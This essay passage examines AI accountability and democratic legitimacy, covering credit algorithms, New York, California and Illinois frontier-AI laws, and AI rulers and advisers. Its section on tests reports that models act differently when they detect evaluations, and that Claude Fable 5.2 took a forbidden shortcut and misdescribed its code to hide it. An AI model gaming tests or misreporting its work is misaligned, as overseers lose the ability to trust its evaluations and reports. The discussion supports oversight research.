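A ban would bring back the loan officers and deprive 100 people in every 1,000 of credit. If the bank published its code, the nurse would learn little from it. Credit matters a great deal and is hard to do without, so the bank should face stricter rules than a film recommendation service. These should require it to use a model simple enough to interpret, assess before launch who would lose out, record every decision, and let applicants appeal to someone who can overturn a refusal. Engineers who notice the effect on nurses should report it, and a regulator or legislature should decide whether lenders may use address histories at all. A consumer group could also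 use AI to search refusals for suspicious patterns. Lechterman discusses this kind of watching from below, which scholars call "sousveillance", as one way AI can make powerful organisations more accountable.

### What accountability cannot supply

None of the four steps settles whether counting address histories is fair. Lechterman concludes that accountability mainly serves to verify compliance with principles people have already agreed on, and that it cannot determine what those principles should be. Officials who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders are, in many respects, highly accountable, as are engineers who report diligently to managers who pursue profit regardless of the harm to society.

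Accountability is only one part of democratic legitimacy. On its own, it may satisfy supporters of the elite conception, such as Schumpeter, but Lechterman notes that more demanding theories set conditions on how people make decisions, including political equality and public deliberation. For example, a regulator could hold every bank strictly to a rule on address histories even if citizens had no part in making it.

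Even so, accounts are useful before anyone agrees on standards. If the algorithm refused every applicant of one religion, people would need the records to discover it, but they could condemn it without a complete theory of fairness. In disputed cases like the nurse's, records of similar refusals would give legislators specific decisions to debate.

### The new state laws

Lechterman wrote in 2021 that governments had proposed many frameworks for AI but passed little legislation. Three American states have since regulated the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained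 with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires their developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

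Illinois went further on oversight with SB 315, which the governor signed in July. The law requires annual audits by independent third parties, as Edinger reported before the signing in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). The first audits will take place in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Until then, the state laws rely mainly on what developers choose to write in their frameworks and report about their failures.

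That fits Lechterman's view that giving accounts can be a first step towards fuller standards. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends the approach on similar grounds, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. But a developer that writes its own framework strongly influences the standard by which others will judge it. The states have at least limited the confusion of competing standards by copying one another. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the Illinois law as modelled on the other two and as part of a push for a state-led national framework in place of federal rules.

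New York's law also repeats the World Bank problem. Developers must report incidents to a state office, but Bot Mutiny notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the people harmed by an incident may never read them. Lechterman accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, and a public report on how a model helped someone make a weapon could itself be dangerous. But greater secrecy makes the public more dependent on the office that reads the reports, which made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Other bodies may help. The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*), and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide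 Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

### Rules for developers or rules for uses

Lechterman's advice to fit rules to context works best for a system with a fixed purpose, such as sentencing software. A general-purpose model may write songs for one customer and assess loans for another, and its developer may not know about either use. The state laws apply to developers based on computing power and revenue, regardless of what their customers do with the models.

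These laws are narrower than the undifferentiated regulation he criticised, although they resemble it. New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. These dangers are present whatever the model is used for, so it makes sense to regulate them at the developer level. In 2021 Lechterman called the prospect of an AI that put its own survival before human interests "somewhat remote", and New York's law now requires developers to plan for loss of control.

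None of this helps the nurse, because an unfair loan refusal falls far below the threshold. She needs rules for lenders. The version of the EU's AI Act that Novelli and colleagues analysed was closer to this approach, with different checks for AI in courts and AI for biometric identification. General-purpose models therefore need both kinds of rule, as well as a duty on developers to give the bank enough information to answer her. Without that duty, the problem of many hands would return, because the bank could blame the model and the developer could blame the bank.

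### Accounts that rest on tests

Safety frameworks and audits depend heavily on tests. So does Lechterman's answer to opacity, which is that engineers can at least check how a system behaves if nobody can read its workings. That answer is weaker if the system behaves differently when tested. Models often produce text saying that they are probably being tested, and *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones in this respect within a few months.

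In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

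In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) reports a small experiment that found a more worrying pattern. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The writer spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. The finding may also agree with the OpenAI result, since the added line hinted at the test's purpose.

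An auditor who announced the purpose of that test would have reported the 7%. Restaurant inspectors handle the same problem by arriving unannounced, but an AI auditor would have to build a test that the model could not tell from ordinary work. Auditors could also rely less on tests. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, divide oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The last two examine what the model did outside tests, but neither is fully reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

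Investigators also cannot rely on the model's own account. In some of peralice's trials, Fable 5.2's description of its solution gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid the shortcut. Someone found the fault by comparing the description with the code, so the record-keeping that Lechterman called "banal but often overlooked" matters more now than it did in 2021. Developers and the companies that use their models need logs of what a system did, kept where the system cannot alter them.

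## Judging whether AI should take political decisions

In January 2021 a research centre at IE University asked people in eleven countries whether they favoured giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm. In Europe 51% were in favour, as were 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. Lechterman opens *The Perfect Politician* with this survey and asks whether people have good reasons to want artificial political leadership. A citizen who followed his method would ask what fault in politics any such proposal would repair, what it assumes democracy is for, and what would be lost. If the proposal is to let an AI rule, the citizen should also ask who would control the AI.

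### What the survey measured

For *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), the Center for the Governance of Change surveyed 2,769 adults, about 250 per country on average, from standing panels whose members receive small rewards for taking part. The samples were representative by age and sex, but not necessarily by education, income or political views.

The wording matters more than the sample. The question asked about both cutting the number of parliamentarians and giving their seats to an algorithm that would use respondents' data "to maximise your interests". Someone who only wanted fewer politicians might have said yes, and few people object to having their interests maximised. The published results show no "don't know" answer, although several other questions in the survey offered one.

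Other answers suggest that many respondents were judging their politicians more than AI. Only about a third of Europeans would rather have AI than a person decide on their work visa, and 15% would choose a robot to drive them home. It would be odd to trust AI to make laws but not to drive. Europeans also ranked ending corruption as the most important step towards restoring their belief in democracy. The centre's academic director connected the result to a "decades long decline" in that belief, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021).

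The same centre had polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries two years earlier. Only a quarter preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they don't show that support doubled. The 2021 survey is good evidence that people are discontented, but it only weakly supports the claim that they want AI to govern them.

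### AI candidates

A chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built one named SAM for a similar purpose. These projects aim to overcome the weaknesses of human politicians, who get tired, take bribes, deceive themselves and know little about much of what they vote on. Software needs no sleep and can search a library in seconds. Since the rest of electoral democracy would stay in place, electing chatbots fits the elite conception of democracy.

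Lechterman's main objection was practical. Elected officials do much more than answer questions, draft bills and vote. They also bargain with rivals, manage staff, sit on committees, run for re-election and meet the people a decision would affect. He thought an advanced AI agent could conceivably do all this, perhaps better than most humans, but that a chatbot could never do it without human supervision.

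AI agents have weakened this objection. As of late 2026, they work alone or in teams on long projects, where they plan, use software and divide up the work. The best evidence of their skill comes from jobs that people can check, such as programming, and negotiating a coalition is a different kind of task. Even so, an argument based on what chatbots cannot do gets weaker as the technology improves.

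Objections of principle do not depend on how capable the AI is. In a 2025 essay that FlaglerLive republished, Lechterman writes that voters expect politicians to show genuine concern for constituents and take responsibility for their choices. Elections also work partly as a threat, because a councillor who cuts the hospital minibus may lose her seat and her reputation, and knowing this makes her careful. Voters could remove an AI councillor too, but it is unclear what the AI would lose, and its developer could enter the same model under another name at the next election.

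### Personal bots and data democracy

The physicist César Hidalgo proposes replacing politicians with personal bots. Each citizen would train a bot by answering surveys and sharing data, and the bots would negotiate with one another to write and approve laws. Hidalgo sees representation itself as the problem. On this view, large societies elect politicians only because millions of people cannot meet and vote on everything, and a vote for a candidate conveys very little about what the voter wants. A bot could convey far more. In the bus example, a patient's bot could argue for the hospital route all year without taking up any of her evenings.

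Hidalgo's plan treats politicians as a means of processing preferences, as the aggregative conception of democracy does. Lechterman's general defence of elected politicians therefore counts against it. In his 2025 essay, he adds that the experts who designed the algorithms would be "de facto kingmakers". Suppose 70 bots represent commuters who want frequent main-road buses and 30 represent patients who want the minibus. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the bots settle this by majority, by need or by trading favours, and that choice largely determines the result. A vote would probably be the only legitimate way to authorise the designers, and it would bring representation back.

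Researchers have started to test parts of this idea with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind current chatbots. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) describe a project that used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict individual voters' preferences. They accept that a good bot might represent its owner more faithfully than politicians do, and say the experiment is worth running. They mainly object that the project treats people's preferences as fixed. If a commuter changed his mind at a public meeting, his bot would keep representing his old preferences. Regular retraining would keep the bot up to date, but it would not replace the public discussion that changed his mind.

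The data democracy that Jamie Susskind describes in *Future Politics* (2018) would not even need a survey. Data on people's journeys, purchases, searches and metabolic rates would reveal what they want in far more detail than an occasional vote. Susskind imagines politicians using this information. Lechterman takes the idea further, reasoning that if politicians exist only to process preferences, a computer could do that more reliably and carry out the policies as well.

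This is also an aggregative proposal, and its weakness is that behaviour reflects people's vices as well as their values. A resident who scrolls on her phone until two in the morning might still vote for a law against addictive apps. Data on her habits would count against the law without showing that she thinks it fair. The government would also have to monitor most of what people do. Schneier and Sanders describe democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into group decisions, and a review on Schneier on Security makes the related criticism that this underplays constitutional limits, public reasoning and political equality.

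### The algocrat

Lechterman imagines the algocrat as an AI that has read everything ever digitised, from Confucius and Judith Butler to patents and restaurant menus. The record is biased, but the algocrat has also read the critics of those biases and can take them into account. It knows what people want, but votes and data would not bind it, and it decides for itself which wants deserve weight. In the bus example, it could ignore a resident who wants to keep poorer people off his street, and choose the hospital route even if most residents preferred something else.

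His argument tests the main justifications of democracy in turn:

1. If results alone justify democracy, people ought to hand power to an AI that reliably governs better.
2. If democracy matters because unequal power creates a hierarchy among people, an AI outside human society may create no such hierarchy.
3. People may also value seeing their social world as their own making, but it is unclear how much this is worth compared with a large reduction in injustice.
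4. The leading justifications may therefore fail to support democracy once such an AI exists.

Lechterman describes two possible responses. One is that democracy may soon be obsolete and should give way when the technology is ready. The other is that democracy is not obsolete, but philosophers need to re-examine the arguments for it. He does not recommend rule by machines. He concludes that anyone troubled by the argument must find stronger foundations for democracy, and he thinks democracy's value may well come from several factors combined.

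### Would it govern better?

Instrumentalists, who value democracy for its results, can object to AI rule on the grounds that present AI is biased, vulnerable to hacking and perhaps liable to develop a survival instinct. Lechterman answers that these problems only justify waiting, because a consistent instrumentalist would be morally obliged to let AI govern if engineers overcame them.

But people would first need to know that the algocrat governed better, and much of politics is a dispute about what "better" means. Measuring how many minutes each bus plan saves doesn't settle whether saving commuters five minutes matters more than getting patients to hospital. Any proof that the algocrat had chosen well would depend on a theory of justice that some residents reject.

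Judging a government by its results includes counting the disasters it might cause. Suppose an elected council governs tolerably, and voters can dismiss a terrible one within four years. The algocrat governs superbly, but each year there is a 1% chance that it goes badly wrong and nobody can remove it. Over fifty years, the chance of such a failure is about 40%. An instrumentalist could reasonably prefer the council. The example does not refute Lechterman's argument, which assumes that engineers have already removed such dangers, but it indicates how much evidence we would need before handing over power.

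Lazar and Manuali give another reason for doubt. Political conflict brings out information that would otherwise stay hidden. For example, an AI that had read every document in the city would still not know what a patient had never had a reason to say. People who take part in public life also come up with proposals that nobody had considered.

### Who would control it?

The argument from equality fails if some people control the algocrat. Whoever trains the system, writes its updates or can switch it off has power over everyone else, even if the system itself has no desire for privileges. Lechterman mentions human manipulation as a reason why present AI would govern badly, but it could also make AI rule unequal.

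In September 2025, for example, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI "minister" named Diella to help fight corruption in public spending, and it addressed parliament that month, Fortune (2025) reported. The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning", according to AI World. The opposition called this unconstitutional, the Albanian Times reported in *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault wrote that a human expert would review each of Diella's recommendations before it became official. In October 2026, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) still put the start of AI use in public procurement in the future.

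Diella therefore has little more than the title of minister, and the appointment added to the prime minister's responsibilities. A state agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging a year after the appointment. A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) had already warned that the government controlled the data and that no independent watchdog could examine how the AI worked.

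A defender of the algocrat could propose one that nobody can alter. It would have no human master, but nobody could correct its mistakes, which makes handing power to it much harder to justify by results. Alternatively, all citizens could share equally the power to change or dismiss it. A social egalitarian could accept that, but the citizens would then be in charge and the AI would work for them, as the council's engineers do.

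Lechterman's work on donors suggests a further reply. He finds a kind donor's power objectionable however good the results, and a benevolent algocrat looks much like such a donor. Citizens could vote to install an algocrat, but if they could never reverse that vote, later generations would live under a ruler they had not authorised. It is an open question whether a machine can dominate people as a person can.

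### What remains of the case for democracy

Some philosophers hold that people would feel alienated from a world shaped by an AI, even if it always served their interests. Residents who chose a mediocre bus network can at least recognise it as theirs. This objection to AI rule is weaker for someone who has lost every vote for twenty years, because she may feel as alienated under democracy as she would under AI rule. Lechterman also accepts that many people might give up this sense of ownership if AI rule greatly reduced injustice.

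Conciliation, one of the six democratic values that Lazar and Manuali identify, may provide a firmer foundation. People with opposing interests need a way to settle disputes that the losers have reason to accept. Everyone understands a majority vote, and those who lose can see how they lost. In his 2023 article, Lechterman suggested that the algocrat might do better than democracy even at settling disputes about who is most competent to rule. It might end disputes about who is the best engineer, but residents who reject its idea of justice would have no reason to defer to its intelligence and would share no procedure with their opponents.

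### AI as an adviser

A more modest defence of AI policymaking leaves humans in office. It draws on the philosopher Jason Brennan's principle that imposing decisions made by an incompetent method is presumptively unjust when a competent one is available. Human judgement has well-known faults, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found no field in which political experts clearly outperformed even crude statistical forecasts. If engineers built an accurate and ethically sound system, governments would therefore have a moral duty to consult it and take its suggestions seriously, though not to obey it.

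This defence also addresses the worry about accountability, on the grounds that correcting one error in an AI system can prevent the same error everywhere. That would help the next patient who needs the minibus, but the one who missed her treatment would still be owed an answer. Somebody would also have to judge whether the system was ethically sound. A council could accept the duty to consult and keep all its authority by asking an AI for ten bus plans, with their effects on each district, then debating them and voting.

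Lazar and Manuali argue that LLMs should be kept well away from formal decisions. A procedure for reconciling competing interests, they say, has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote with constitutional protection for minorities meets that standard, but an LLM does not, because nobody can retrace how it turned people's views into an answer, and rivals would have strong reasons to manipulate it. In one experiment they discuss, a model wrote statements to represent participants' views, and 84% of participants said theirs captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. That is a striking result for a survey tool, but if the statements became law, the other 16% would need a reason to accept them.

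Lazar and Manuali would rather use LLMs to improve public debate, for instance by moderating online discussion, translating official information or helping people find it. Lechterman is more hopeful about using AI in organised deliberation. In his 2025 essay, he praises the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that helped trial groups reach consensus on divisive topics. Lazar and Manuali doubt that success in such experiments would carry over to real politics, where people have more at stake and less reason to compromise.

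Advice can also shape a decision before anyone votes. Suppose 10,000 residents comment on the bus plan and a model summarises their comments for the council. If the summary leaves out forty letters from dialysis patients, the councillors will vote without knowing about the plan's worst effect. Lazar and Manuali warn that models tend to reproduce common points and miss rare but important ones. They reviewed research up to mid-2024, and newer models may do better. The council could still publish the summary so that residents can check whether it includes their concerns.

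### Representation and artificial citizens

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman said he was not arguing that electoral democracy is superior to direct democracy. But in *Recoding Democracy*, according to the publisher's description, he defends representative democracy "selectively reinforced by AI" and rejects "fantasies of AI-powered direct democracy". The Journal of Democracy article *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) supports his caution, arguing that generative AI makes citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent by helping people draft laws, mobilise supporters and personalise their persuasion, but also erodes deliberation and trust. For example, if residents could force a new vote on the buses every week, they would have little time to think about each one.

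The description also says that the possibility of rule by intelligent machines threatens democracy's philosophical foundations, and that the book offers a way to strengthen them, as the 2024 chapter urged. The book's boldest claim is that AI citizenship is possible, though this falls well short of proposing that today's chatbots should vote. It also discusses justice between human and artificial citizens.

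AI citizenship would complicate the algocrat argument, which depends on the AI ruler being outside human society. If some AI systems could be fellow citizens, an AI ruler might be a member of society with far more power than everyone else, and the social egalitarian's objection to hierarchy would apply. Equal voting would also be difficult. A company that ran 200,000 copies of one system could outvote a city of 100,000 adults, unless artificial citizens had no vote or the law treated the copies as one citizen.

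In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. His concern about responsibility also applies to ordinary cases. If a bank's credit algorithm were a legal person, the bank might tell the nurse it had refused to take her complaint to the algorithm. Companies are already legal persons, and although courts can sometimes hold their directors liable, people also use companies to avoid paying for harm they cause. Advocates of AI citizenship would have to explain which humans remain answerable when an AI citizen does wrong.
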